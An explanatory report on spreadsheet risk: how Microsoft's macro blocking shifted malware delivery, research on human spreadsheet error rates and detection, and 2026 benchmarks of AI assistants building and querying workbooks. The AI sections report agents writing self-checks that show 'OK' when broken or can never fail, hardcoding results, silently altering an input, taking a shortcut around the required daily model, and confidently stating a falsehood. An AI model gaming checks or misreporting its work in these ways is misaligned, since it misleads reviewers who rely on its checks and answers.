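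Attackers had relied on the "Enable Content" button for eight years, but most of the formats that replaced macros did not last long. Attackers used disk images, a type of container file, partly because the files inside did not receive the Mark of the Web. A Microsoft update in November 2022 sharply reduced their use, according to SC Media's *Default macro blocking prompts new malware distribution modes*. In 2023, IBM found the most common type of disk image in only 3 percent of the malicious archives and containers it saw. Attackers then tried attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, for about three months, until Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside those too.

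By the end of 2023, attackers had largely settled on web links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. IBM says this is because no company can block every link and PDF, since legitimate senders use them constantly. Disk images were easy to filter out because hardly anyone emails them for legitimate reasons.

### Limits on Excel's other active content

Microsoft placed similar limits on parts of Excel that the VBA block did not cover. Excel 4.0 macros, which use an older language, date from 1992. Redmond Magazine's *Excel Subscriptions Getting XLM Macro Blocking by Default* (2022) reported that Microsoft disabled them by default only in January 2022, nearly thirty years after VBA had replaced them. Until then, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default*, the defence had been to convince each Excel user to turn them off. Emotet's busy March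 came two months after this change, which suggests that many computers had not received it or that people were still turning the macros back on.

XLL files are add-ins that extend Excel with compiled code. Proofpoint saw slightly more attacks using them after Microsoft's announcement about Excel 4.0 macros, but far fewer than attacks using shortcut or container files. Microsoft began blocking XLL files from the internet in 2023. Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) is now off by default too.

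The last change affected links between workbooks. Microsoft scheduled it for October 2025 to July 2026, and it stops Excel from refreshing links to file types that Excel's security settings block. Links to ordinary workbooks still work, so most people who use links should notice no difference.

### Is removing a feature better than asking?

People often conclude from this history that taking a capability away by default protects users better than asking them. The record supports a narrower conclusion:

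| Setting | What a user had to do to run an unsigned macro from outside | Macro malware at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Office 97 | Answer yes to a question | Widespread |
| Office 2000 to 2003 | Lower the security setting | Slow decline after 2001 |
| Office 2007 until the 2022 block | Click a button, or two after Protected View arrived | Rare until 2014, then common |
| Block on files marked as from the internet | Remove the mark from the file | Almost absent from email data after March 2023 |

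Macros were off by default under every setting except the first, yet attackers still did very well in the eight years after 2014. The default mattered much less than the effort needed to override it. When overriding it took one click, a picture of an arrow could persuade people to do it. Changing a security setting or a file's properties takes several steps outside the document, which gives people time to wonder why they would have to do that to read an invoice.

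None of these changes removed macros, so a patient attacker can still talk someone through unblocking a file, and a company can still trust a folder it shouldn't. Removing a feature completely is less common, although OpenAI later did so when it removed script writing from its Google Sheets product.

Attackers moved to other formats, so we can't assume that harm fell as much as macro attacks did. More than 80 percent of the files that IBM found inside malicious archives and containers in 2023 were ordinary Windows programs, which also depend on someone deciding to open them. But criminals had used macros for years because they worked, and having to find a new replacement every few months must have taken time and money. The block probably did reduce harm, though nobody has measured by how much.

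Blocking macros also caused problems for honest users. In a comment on Microsoft's announcement, the owner of a business that produces Excel reports wrote that clients complained about blocked macros every day. Another company had bought a signing certificate so that its clients' IT departments would accept its financial model. A third user found that Outlook marked the same colleague's attachments for some recipients but not for others. Annoyed users are the most likely to comment, so these complaints don't show how common the problem was. The benefit is even harder to see, because people whose computers weren't infected have no reason to comment.

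Lagadec suggested a way to block fewer legitimate macros in 2019. Most legitimate macros only calculate, format or change the contents of their own file, while malware usually needs to start programs or give commands to the computer. Microsoft could let the first group run freely and require a signature or extra permission for the second. The 2022 block does not make this distinction, so it stops a macro that tidies column widths along with one that installs ransomware. However, Lagadec's approach would protect the computer better than the spreadsheet, because a macro limited to its own file could still change the figures in it.

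## How often do people get spreadsheets wrong, and do they notice?

People make mistakes when they build and edit workbooks, so the figures can be wrong without any attacker or macro. Researchers have measured these mistakes since the 1980s by watching people build small spreadsheets, auditing workbooks that organisations use, and planting errors to see who finds them. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii ran several of the experiments and compiled results from many others.

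### Errors in small test spreadsheets

In a typical laboratory study, participants read a word problem and turn it into a spreadsheet. In one of Panko's tasks, they prepare a bid to build a wall from lava rock or brick, given the wall's dimensions, the crew's hours and wages, the price of the materials and a profit margin. The researchers know the right answer, so they can find every error, which nobody can be sure of doing in a company's own workbook.

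*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an average cell error rate of 3.9 percent for 14 studies in which a total of 967 people worked alone. The cell error rate is the share of cells that contain an error. Researchers usually count only the cell where a mistake starts, not later cells that inherit the wrong number. Professional programmers do about as badly. In four large collections of code inspections, 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines contained an error. The main difference is that software companies spend about a third of their effort on testing, while spreadsheet authors rarely test.

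An earlier compilation, *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), looked at whole spreadsheets. About half of those built in experiments had at least one error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. The share with errors ranged from 24 to 86 percent across studies, depending partly on how hard the task was.

In the wall task, only 3 percent of the errors were mechanical, such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell. Another 44 percent were errors of logic, and 53 percent were omissions, mostly because people forgot to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. Panko attributes the high share of omissions to the wording of the task, and in another experiment it was 31 percent. Omissions are particularly hard to find later, because nothing on the sheet looks wrong when a cost has been left out.

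In the wall task, 24 percent of business students with considerable spreadsheet experience at work made an error, compared with 35 percent of less experienced business students and 35 percent of undergraduates. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of experience.

### How small error rates add up

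A cell error rate of 2 percent sounds tolerable until one considers how many cells have to be right. Suppose each of n cells is wrong with probability e, and an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n cells are right is then (1 - e)^n, so the chance of at least one error is:

1 - (1 - e)^n

With an error rate of 2 percent per cell, the chance that at least one of 50 cells is wrong is 1 - 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. With 100 cells, it is 87 percent. If the cells form a chain of calculations that leads to one total, an error in any of them can make the total wrong.

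The wall task is a rough test of this formula. The model solution has 25 cells, and undergraduates had a cell error rate of 2.2 percent, so about 43 percent of their spreadsheets should have contained an error. In fact, 35 percent did, probably because errors cluster. A student who misreads the problem may make three mistakes in one spreadsheet, so the same number of errors affects fewer spreadsheets.

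Copying formulas violates the assumption of independence much more seriously. To fill a thousand rows, people usually write one formula and copy it down the column. If that formula has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of an error anywhere in fifty exact copies is still 2 percent, rather than the 64 percent it would be if the formulas were independent. But if the original is wrong, all the copies are wrong too.

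Copying can also introduce an error into a correct formula. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sheet with an exchange rate in A2 and an amount in B2. The formula `=A2*B2` converts the amount. When the user copies it down a row, the program changes it to `=A3*B3`, and because A3 is empty, the result is 0. The user should have written `$A$2`, which keeps the reference fixed when the formula is copied. A zero is easy to spot, but if A3 had held some other number, the result might have looked plausible.

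Copying greatly increases the number of wrong cells in real workbooks. Stephen Powell and two colleagues at Dartmouth College audited 50 workbooks for *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008). They found 483 mistakes, which had spread to 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells. Counting every affected cell gives an error rate of 1.79 percent, while counting each mistake once gives 0.18 percent. Both rates are correct, but readers need to know which one they are looking at.

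The median workbook in this sample had 1,294 formulas. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, at least one error would be practically certain. But only 105 or 193 of the formulas were distinct, depending on which software counted them. At the same error rate for distinct formulas, the chance of at least one error is still between 65 and 86 percent, and each error is likely to affect many cells.

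### Errors that appear after the work is finished

The compounding formula also doesn't account for correct cells that later become wrong. People insert rows, sort lists and move cells, and the program adjusts the affected formulas in ways they may not expect. The club treasurer who adds five members below a sum and reports the old total has made this kind of error.

Coblenz and colleagues asked five graduate students what would happen if someone inserted a row directly above a range that a formula adds up. None of them knew that the new row stays outside the sum. The researchers then gave tasks of this kind to 25 other people. Twelve used Google Sheets and the rest used Kale, a prototype whose formulas can refer only to single cells, whole rows or whole columns. The Google Sheets users often broke correct formulas, and the Kale users completed the tasks correctly more often. The researchers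 chose the tasks to provoke these errors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary work.

Another late error occurs when a user types a number over a formula, usually without realising that the cell contained one. The sheet may stay correct until someone changes an input. According to Panko, a survey at an Australian mining company found overwritten formulas in about 30 percent of its spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents this, but at least half of the spreadsheets in the surveys Panko cites had no such protection.

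### What audits of working spreadsheets find

The most quoted figure in this field is that 94 percent of spreadsheets contain errors. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), a literature review, repeats it from earlier work. Panko gives the same figure as an average for 85 workbooks that auditors inspected intensively, often over several days.

Powell's group questioned the figure in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008). They also conducted a further audit in which they could question the people who had built the workbooks, described in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008). The results of these and earlier audits depend heavily on what the auditors counted:

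| Who did the audit | Workbooks | Share with errors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax inspectors, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| Coopers & Lybrand, accountants | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, accountants | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Auditors of project finance models | 30 | 100% | Queries about early versions |
| Powell and colleagues, without the authors' help | 50 | 94% | Wrong formulas and data, and fixed numbers inside formulas |
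| Powell and colleagues, with the authors' help | 25 | 64% | Errors the authors confirmed |

The project finance models are the weakest part of the evidence. They account for 30 of the 43 workbooks behind another of Panko's averages, a cell error rate of 5.2 percent. But as Powell and colleagues point out, the auditors had queried 6.9 percent of the distinct formulas, and a query is not necessarily an error. The models also went through an average of six revisions before completion. Three of the seven sources behind the 94 percent figure were unpublished, and most gave little or no explanation of what they meant by an error.

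Powell's audit of 50 workbooks is better documented. The auditors were students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training, who spent an average of just over three hours on each workbook. They found errors in 47, coincidentally also 94 percent. However, 182 of the 483 mistakes were fixed numbers inside formulas, such as a tax rate typed into a calculation instead of into its own cell. This is a bad habit because someone may forget to update the number when the rate changes, but the result may be correct at the time. Without these cases, the share of affected cells falls from 1.79 percent to about 1 percent.

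In the audit that involved the workbooks' authors, two researchers independently examined each of the 25 workbooks and then took their doubts to the person who had built it. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. The rest were poor practice or not problems at all. Nine workbooks had no confirmed errors. Volunteers supplied their own workbooks, and Powell's group had asked for ones they understood well, so the sample may be better than average. Still, an auditor who can't talk to the author will probably report many errors that aren't there, and will miss others because the formula looks reasonable.

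### How much the errors matter

Of the 117 confirmed errors, 47 had no effect on the results, often because a formula referred to a wrong cell that happened to contain the same number as the right one. Most of the remaining errors changed the affected figure by less than 10 percent, but the largest came to more than $110 million. Some spreadsheet authors already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had left it because the answer was close enough.

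That attitude is sensible for a calculation nobody uses any more, but riskier for one still in use. A formula that refers to the wrong cell gives the right answer only as long as that cell and the correct one hold the same value, and nothing warns the user when the values stop matching.

Powell and colleagues had expected companies to take more care with important spreadsheets, but found no sign that they did. One of the best workbooks they audited was a staff rota for a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have given someone two shifts in a row. Some of the worst workbooks calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions. But at one small consulting company, all five workbooks were free of errors, so high error rates are not inevitable.

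We can therefore be fairly confident that most large workbooks contain at least one error, but we know much less about how many contain one that matters. Coopers & Lybrand found results that were wrong by at least 5 percent in nine out of ten workbooks. Experienced auditors whom Panko interviewed in 2003 said that about 5 percent of workbooks had serious errors. Different ideas of "serious" probably explain much of this gap. Coopers & Lybrand may also have seen worse workbooks than usual, since people are more likely to pay for an audit when they are already worried.

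### Finding errors in someone else's spreadsheet

People are much worse at finding spreadsheet errors than at avoiding them. They get 95 to 99 percent of cells right when they build a spreadsheet, but they find only about 60 percent of the errors when they inspect one. The 60 percent figure is Panko's average for nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Anyone who reviews a workbook built by an AI assistant also has to find errors by inspection.

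Most of these experiments used planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided this problem by using spreadsheets in which students had made their own mistakes. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56 percent, so planted errors seem a reasonable substitute when people do the checking.

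The students found 69 percent of the errors in which the author had the right plan but carried it out badly, for example by typing the wrong number. They found only 48 percent of the errors in which the plan itself was wrong, and these made up 84 percent of the total. To notice a wrong plan, a checker has to know what the spreadsheet should have calculated, which usually means going back to the original problem.

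Professionals correct somewhat more spreadsheet errors than students. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a workbook of payroll and office expenses and recorded every cell that people selected. Thirteen professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72 percent of the errors, and 34 students corrected 58 percent. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and differences in how much they inspected accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in their scores. Many of the missed errors were therefore probably in cells people hadn't selected.

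But people often selected a cell without correcting the error in it. One formula tested whether spending was above 7,000, though a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals looked at this formula twice, yet only 38 percent corrected it, compared with 58 percent of the students, perhaps because the professionals understood the formula at a glance and didn't read the number closely. In another cell, 46 percent of the professionals noticed an error but replaced it with another error.

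People find more errors when they work in groups. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which people working alone found 63 percent of planted errors and teams of three found 83 percent. Bishop and McDaid combined the corrections of every possible set of three students and got an average of 81 percent.

If each of three people had an independent 63 percent chance of finding each error, together they would miss only 0.37^3, or about 5 percent, of the errors. Panko's teams missed 17 percent, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. A third checker with the same training as the first two is likely to overlook many of the same errors.

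Many people only glance over the results to see whether they look reasonable. Panko thinks this is a fine way to start, but found no evidence that it removes many errors or even catches the most serious ones. A wrong total looks like any other number, so unlike a program that crashes, it gives the user no reason to go back and check.

### What checking software adds

Software that flags suspicious cells has performed very differently across studies. Aurigemma and Panko tested Excel's built-in error checking and a commercial tool called Spreadsheet Professional on the same 97 student errors. Five students ran both programs, which gave the software 970 chances to flag an error usefully. It did so five times, even though the students were told to give it the benefit of the doubt. In Powell's audit of 50 workbooks, software led the auditors to about 80 percent of the mistakes they found.

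Powell's auditors relied heavily on the software's maps, which show where a formula breaks the pattern of its neighbours, while Aurigemma and Panko tested only its flags. Powell's auditors also ran the software before reading the formulas themselves, so it could catch errors before they did. Many of the mistakes they found were fixed numbers inside formulas, which a program can detect easily. And since they could not ask what a workbook was meant to calculate, they probably missed many planning errors, the type that made up most of the student errors.

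Checking the flags also takes time. In Powell and colleagues' audit, 90 percent of the flags from Spreadsheet Professional's automatic tests pointed to cells without an error, and the tests missed 64 percent of the cells that had one. Software seems most useful for errors that people can't see. In an experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, 82 percent of the checking programs detected a number stored as text, compared with 15 percent of people. None of the programs detected a typing error in the data, while 32 percent of people did.

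### Why authors trust their own work

People who build spreadsheets could make up for weak checking by checking more, but most see little need to. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), Panko asked students who had just built a two-year income forecast how likely it was that they had made an error. Those who had worked alone estimated 18 percent on average, but 86 percent of them had made one. Groups of three estimated 13 percent, and 27 percent of the groups had made one. When Panko later showed one class these results and asked who had got the task right, well over half raised their hands.

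Like the students, experienced developers in an older study were "quite confident" in their spreadsheets, but 63 percent of those spreadsheets contained errors. Panko argues that people feel confident because they remember the mistakes they correct but can't know how many are left. Fixing a few errors therefore makes the work feel safer. In a second experiment, students put their chance of an error at 49 percent before building their spreadsheets and 38 percent after finishing.

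Experts in other fields judge their own accuracy well if they get regular and detailed feedback. Bridge players, for example, judge theirs well because they see how each hand turns out and analyse it. Spreadsheet authors seldom get this kind of feedback. If nobody tests the workbook, the author never learns that it was wrong, and each apparent success makes testing look less necessary.

The second experiment also tested a warning. Before they began, about half of the 55 students read that 80 percent of earlier students had made errors in one of the two tasks and 40 percent in the other. Of those who read this, 75 percent still made an error in at least one spreadsheet, compared with 93 percent of the rest. Only about seven students who read the warning and two who didn't got both spreadsheets right, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

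People also seem to underestimate how quickly the chance of an error grows with the number of cells. The students estimated their chance of an error in any one cell at 12.5 percent, which was far too high. Across the 42 cells of the larger task, that rate would imply a 99.6 percent chance of at least one error, yet their estimates for the whole spreadsheet were much lower. In another experiment that Panko cites, people had more confidence in a long, neatly formatted spreadsheet than in short or untidy ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors.

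### What happens when nobody notices

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, an association of researchers and practitioners, has collected public reports of spreadsheet failures for two decades. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 of them, dating from 1995 to 2026, and attributes 71 to ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling. The consequences include financial losses, a wrongly announced election count and, in Public Health England's Covid case, harm to public health. Most of the reports come from the press, so they illustrate how much damage an error can do but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

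Some of the most expensive cases began with a single wrong entry at organisations that could afford all the checking they wanted. In January 1995, an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out the minus sign in front of a $1.3 billion loss, which turned it into a gain. The fund had to tell its shareholders that it would not pay a dividend it had promised. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because someone had entered a wrong date when calculating the benchmark the fund has to follow.

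In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90 percent of GDP, and governments cited the finding to justify spending cuts. Other economists later obtained the spreadsheet and found that the formula for the average covered too few rows, leaving out five countries. They also disputed some of the methods. The formula error came to light because people outside the original team could open the file.

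In 2012, the model JPMorgan used to measure the risk of its "London Whale" trades contained a logic error. It divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller than it was. The error probably doesn't fully explain the bank's $6.2 billion loss, although Coblenz and colleagues attribute the loss to a spreadsheet error. The bank's own inquiry also found that staff had approved the model under pressure, had too few resources and kept it running by copying and pasting data by hand.

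In genetics, Excel itself introduced errors by converting gene names such as SEPT1 into dates, as it does with entries such as 10-4. A 2016 study of 35,175 Excel files published alongside scientific papers found these errors in about one in five genetics papers with gene lists in Excel. In 2020, the body that names human genes changed some of the names so that Excel would not convert them. A follow-up study published in 2021 found that the errors were still appearing.

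A spreadsheet can also do serious harm when every number in it is correct. In 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request by publishing a spreadsheet. One tab contained the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and civilian staff, putting them at risk of attack. In 2022, hidden rows in a Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. A court order kept that breach out of the news for nearly two years while the British government secretly resettled people whose lives might be in danger.

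Thorne and Collins count 12 cases of hidden or embedded data, eight of them since 2020. Some of this rise may come from closer reporting, since public bodies now have to explain such breaches. But similar leaks continued after Britain's data protection regulator told public authorities in November 2023 to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to information requests. South Gloucestershire Council, for example, published a file whose hidden sheets contained the personal details of 625 people who had commented on a planning application.

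Thorne and Collins recommend releasing a PDF or a CSV file instead of the workbook. A CSV file has no hidden sheets, but Excel normally includes hidden rows in it, so someone has to open the exported file and read it before publication. If members of the public wrote some of the entries, as they do in a planning consultation, the export also needs protection against formula injection.

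## How accurate are AI assistants at spreadsheet work, and who catches their errors?

AI assistants can now build a small spreadsheet correctly in a few minutes, but most of the large workbooks they produce still have faults that a professional would need to fix. The best scores range from 12 percent on one kind of task to more than 90 percent on another, mainly because the tests differ in how much work they require and how strictly that work is graded.

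### Small tasks

Panko's wall task is also a popular test for AI. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) tested models from the first half of 2025 on a version that used Welsh granite instead of lava rock. Sixteen models calculated both bids correctly, and at least four did not. About a third of Panko's undergraduates had made an error in their version.

Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, tested Anthropic's side panel in spring 2026 on the wall task and four other teaching problems. The panel produced a workbook with working formulas for each problem within a few minutes. The results matched those of models Grossman and Hsu knew to be correct, and still matched after they changed some inputs. The two stronger Claude models made no modelling errors, while the weakest, Haiku, sometimes made glaring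 ones. A year earlier, Grossman and two other colleagues had found ChatGPT very limited at this kind of work.

Five problems is a small sample, and the wall task has been in print since 1998, so the models may have learned from published solutions. But Claude also solved an exercise that, as far as Grossman and Hsu know, nobody had given to an AI before.

The hardest of the five problems, about a power company, came with 101 numbers. Claude changed one of them without being asked, which changed the result in the sixth significant digit. That was too small to matter to a business. Grossman and Hsu could detect it because they already had the right answer, which someone using an assistant for real work normally doesn't have.

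Assistants also do well on short jobs in existing spreadsheets. Ma, Zhang and colleagues took the test questions in *SpreadsheetBench* from online Excel forums, where people ask, for example, how to extract part of the text from a column of cells. In 2026, GPT for Work reported in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* that its assistant ranked second on the public leaderboard, behind one with 94.25 percent.

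### Building a financial workbook from scratch

Professional workbooks are much larger. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a test called MBABench-2.0. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, which include company valuations, debt schedules and personal finance calculators. Each task starts with a workbook that contains instructions, assumptions, data and a list of questions. The assistant must design and build everything else. The longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

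Poeltl and colleagues tested more than 20 agents, each a model paired with the software it works through. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best, with a pass rate of 16 percent. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* gives 15.8 percent, or 16 of the 101 tasks, and lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code second, at 7.9 percent. Many of the weaker agents passed no tasks.

To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and meet nearly all the other criteria that apply to it. It can miss one of the most important of these and up to seven less important ones. There are 129 criteria in total, covering such things as error checks, readable formulas and right-aligned numbers, and between 105 and 126 apply to any one task. Every agent received a written house style but did not see the criteria.

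Fixed rules grade 20 of the criteria, and an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades the other 109. Experts graded 12 of the workbooks separately. The judge reported a fault in 1.82 percent of the cases where the experts found none, so a perfect workbook would still pass about 95 percent of the time. It missed 11.1 percent of the faults the experts found. The judge therefore isn't harsh enough to explain the low pass rate, though the standard itself is demanding.

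The results are much better when only the numbers are graded. The top agents largely solve the easy tasks. The best agent got every answer right on 59 percent of tasks of medium difficulty and above, and on 45 percent of the hardest ones.

If anyone will use a workbook again, it needs correct formulas as well as correct numbers. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of this test, describes a workbook in which Claude added up the wrong set of quarters and still got the right answer, because the quarterly figures were so similar. In another task, Claude filled the results columns of a trading simulation with correct numbers it had calculated elsewhere. The columns contained no formulas, so the results would not have changed if the user had edited an input.

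The product can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra had a much higher pass rate in Codex than in ChatGPT, and Fable 5.1 did much better in Claude Code than in Claude for Excel. The share of correct answers varied far less between commercial products. Poeltl and colleagues also found that workbooks made in the Excel side panels were harder to audit than workbooks made by the same models in their companies' own apps. The side-panel workbooks often lacked names for the main inputs, sources for the assumptions and notes explaining the formulas.

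### One task in detail

One MBABench-2.0 task is to model a company's profits, cash and balance sheet for every day over ten years, value the company, and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that this would take a person about nine hours.

Each step is simple, but there are many ways to get one slightly wrong. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the yearly cost of $36,500 by 12 gets $3,041.67 for both months. Some costs average $100 a day over the week but occur only on weekdays, so they should be entered as $140 per weekday. If the agent doesn't deduct an expense from cash, the balance is wrong on every later day.

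The valuation is also circular, because it depends on a discount rate that itself depends on the value of the company's shares. The modeller has to guess a value, calculate the result, use that result as the next guess and repeat until the two agree. An agent that guesses $60 million, gets $80 million and stops has produced a believable number that is inconsistent with the discount rate used to calculate it.

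Only Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly. Seven agents gave a balance of 933.6 million instead of the amount of cash that had moved, which was 26.4 million. The Chinese AI Kimi K3 avoided most of the work by building a monthly model with 120 periods instead of the daily one.

Even the Cowork workbook did not pass. Its dates and ten-year horizon were fixed, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially. These limits would not matter to someone who needs the 130 answers once, but a finance team that needs to move the start date by three months would have to rebuild part of the model.

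### Where the wrong answers come from

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong final answer and assigned it a cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line went unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
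| Building error | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The stronger agents made far fewer technical errors than the weaker ones, but they misread instructions and misjudged professional conventions about as often. Among the stronger agents (the 12 based on Claude and GPT models), misreading and poor judgment caused 85 percent of the wrong attempts, while building and delivery problems caused 13 percent. For the other eight agents, the figures were 52 and 47 percent.

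Reviewers can easily spot a blank answer cell or a #NAME? error. A salary formula that pays people twice is harder to catch because it is valid, consistent with the cells around it and wrong only in relation to the instructions. People are particularly likely to miss errors of this sort, in which the plan itself is wrong.

### Checks that show "OK" when they are broken

Good financial workbooks contain their own checks, such as a test that the balance sheet balances, and a single cell that shows whether they all passed. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, that cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks were broken.

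In one workbook by the model Grok 4.6, the summary cell counted how many checks showed "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. But a check whose formula breaks shows an error value such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the count stayed at zero and the summary cell showed "OK".

Other checks worked but could never fail. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the top-ranked agent, set a forecast to the average of the past five years and tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. Poeltl and colleagues found that the agents often built checks from their own calculations in this way, so the checks could confirm only that the workbook was internally consistent.

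People write weak checks too, and many spreadsheets have no checks. But a check that can't fail may do more harm than no check, because a reviewer who sees a tab of passed checks has a reason to stop looking for errors.

### Questions about an existing workbook

Many people ask an assistant about a workbook they already have. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested this in *GDP.xlsx*, a November paper from the data company Surge AI, using 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields. The workbooks and CSV files range from a few dozen filled cells to more than 300,000. The requests are short and rarely specify where to look.

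In the scores of 30 September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3 percent of its attempts, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3 percent. The median pass rate of the 20 configurations tested was 19.3 percent. An attempt passes only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are about 11 on average. Many requests require a complete list with nothing extra.

One request was to list the tenancies that had a discount ending or a break clause that could still be used. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine correct tenancies and no wrong ones. The three it missed were on a separate tab of break clauses, and a filter hid one of them. A property manager who relied on this answer could miss a deadline, so counting it as a failure seems fair.

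In another case, a company wanted to know which products were cleared for production. GPT-6 Astra recommended two and stated confidently, but falsely, that the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab did, and it showed that only one of the products was cleared.

Each test author started from work in which leading AI models had already failed them, so the test leaves out requests that those models handled well. The scores are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they do not show how often assistants fail at ordinary requests, for which users should expect a better result than 38 percent.

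### Completing and repairing workbooks

In June 2026, researchers from Renmin University of China and three companies published *SpreadsheetBench 2*, a harder successor to the test based on forum questions. It has 321 tasks in which the assistant completes a business workbook, repairs one or makes charts from one. The average task involves about 12 sheets and changes to 594 cells.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 34.89 percent overall. It scored 52.58 percent on filling in templates, 34 percent on financial models and 12 percent on debugging, which meant finding and fixing planted errors without knowing where they were. Apart from charts, a task counted as correct only if every cell matched the reference workbook, including those that should not have changed.

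The researchers found that most of Claude's failures happened because it looked at too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells. In one banking model, Claude wrote standard finance formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but the references didn't match the workbook's layout, and only 4.1 percent of the cells came out right.

The team also tested four commercial spreadsheet products on 30 of the harder tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4 percent, and none beat the leading models run through the researchers' own software. One of the companies involved, Shortcut AI, sells a spreadsheet agent.

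These scores are dated 26 March 2026 on the leaderboard that Ma and colleagues maintain, which still listed only the original eight models in June. The autumn tests include several newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so 34.89 percent probably understates what assistants can do now.

### Speed and progress

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) gives more recent results for building financial models. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67 percent accuracy, and each test took about half an hour and cost $15.93. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.34 percent and took less than ten minutes per test.

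| Source | Work tested | Date of scores | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Completing, repairing and charting business workbooks | March 2026 | 34.89% overall, 12% on debugging |
| Garre and colleagues | Answering requests about existing files | September 2026 | 38.3% |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Building finance workbooks from scratch | October 2026 | 16% passed; 59% had all answers right on medium and harder tasks |
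| Vals AI | Building financial models | October 2026 | 76.67% accuracy |

Two success rates for AI assistants on almost the same kind of spreadsheet work, from the same month, were 16 percent and 77 percent. They can't be averaged or treated as competing estimates because the tasks and grading differed. The 16 percent figure is the share of workbooks with correct answers and very few other faults.

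Poeltl and colleagues found that agents took far less time than the estimates for human modellers. But those estimates cover building the whole workbook, while the agents' times don't include anyone checking or repairing the result. Grossman and Hsu think an experienced analyst would probably still save a lot of time after checking. They doubt that beginners would, because beginners can't judge whether the output is right. Both views are plausible, but neither is based on measured checking times.

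Newer versions also do better. In Garre and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Sonnet 5, GPT 6.1 Sol beat GPT 6 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leading researchers had still been testing as a top model that spring. If progress continues at a similar pace, the pass rates given here will soon be out of date.

### Why pass rates and human error rates are not comparable

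A 16 percent pass rate can't be compared directly with the 3.9 percent of cells that people get wrong in experiments, because the pass rate is measured per workbook and the error rate per cell. Even a tiny error rate per cell can produce a low pass rate, so the two figures are not evidence that people are much better than AI assistants.

The financial models in *SpreadsheetBench 2* require changes to about 1,165 cells each. Suppose an assistant has an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting each cell wrong. The chance that the whole workbook is right is then:

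0.999^1165 ≈ 0.31

An assistant that got 99.9 percent of cells right would therefore pass fewer than a third of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 90 percent of the required cells right on average and 34 percent of the workbooks completely right. Its errors must have been concentrated in some of the tasks, because almost no workbook would have been correct if they had been spread evenly.

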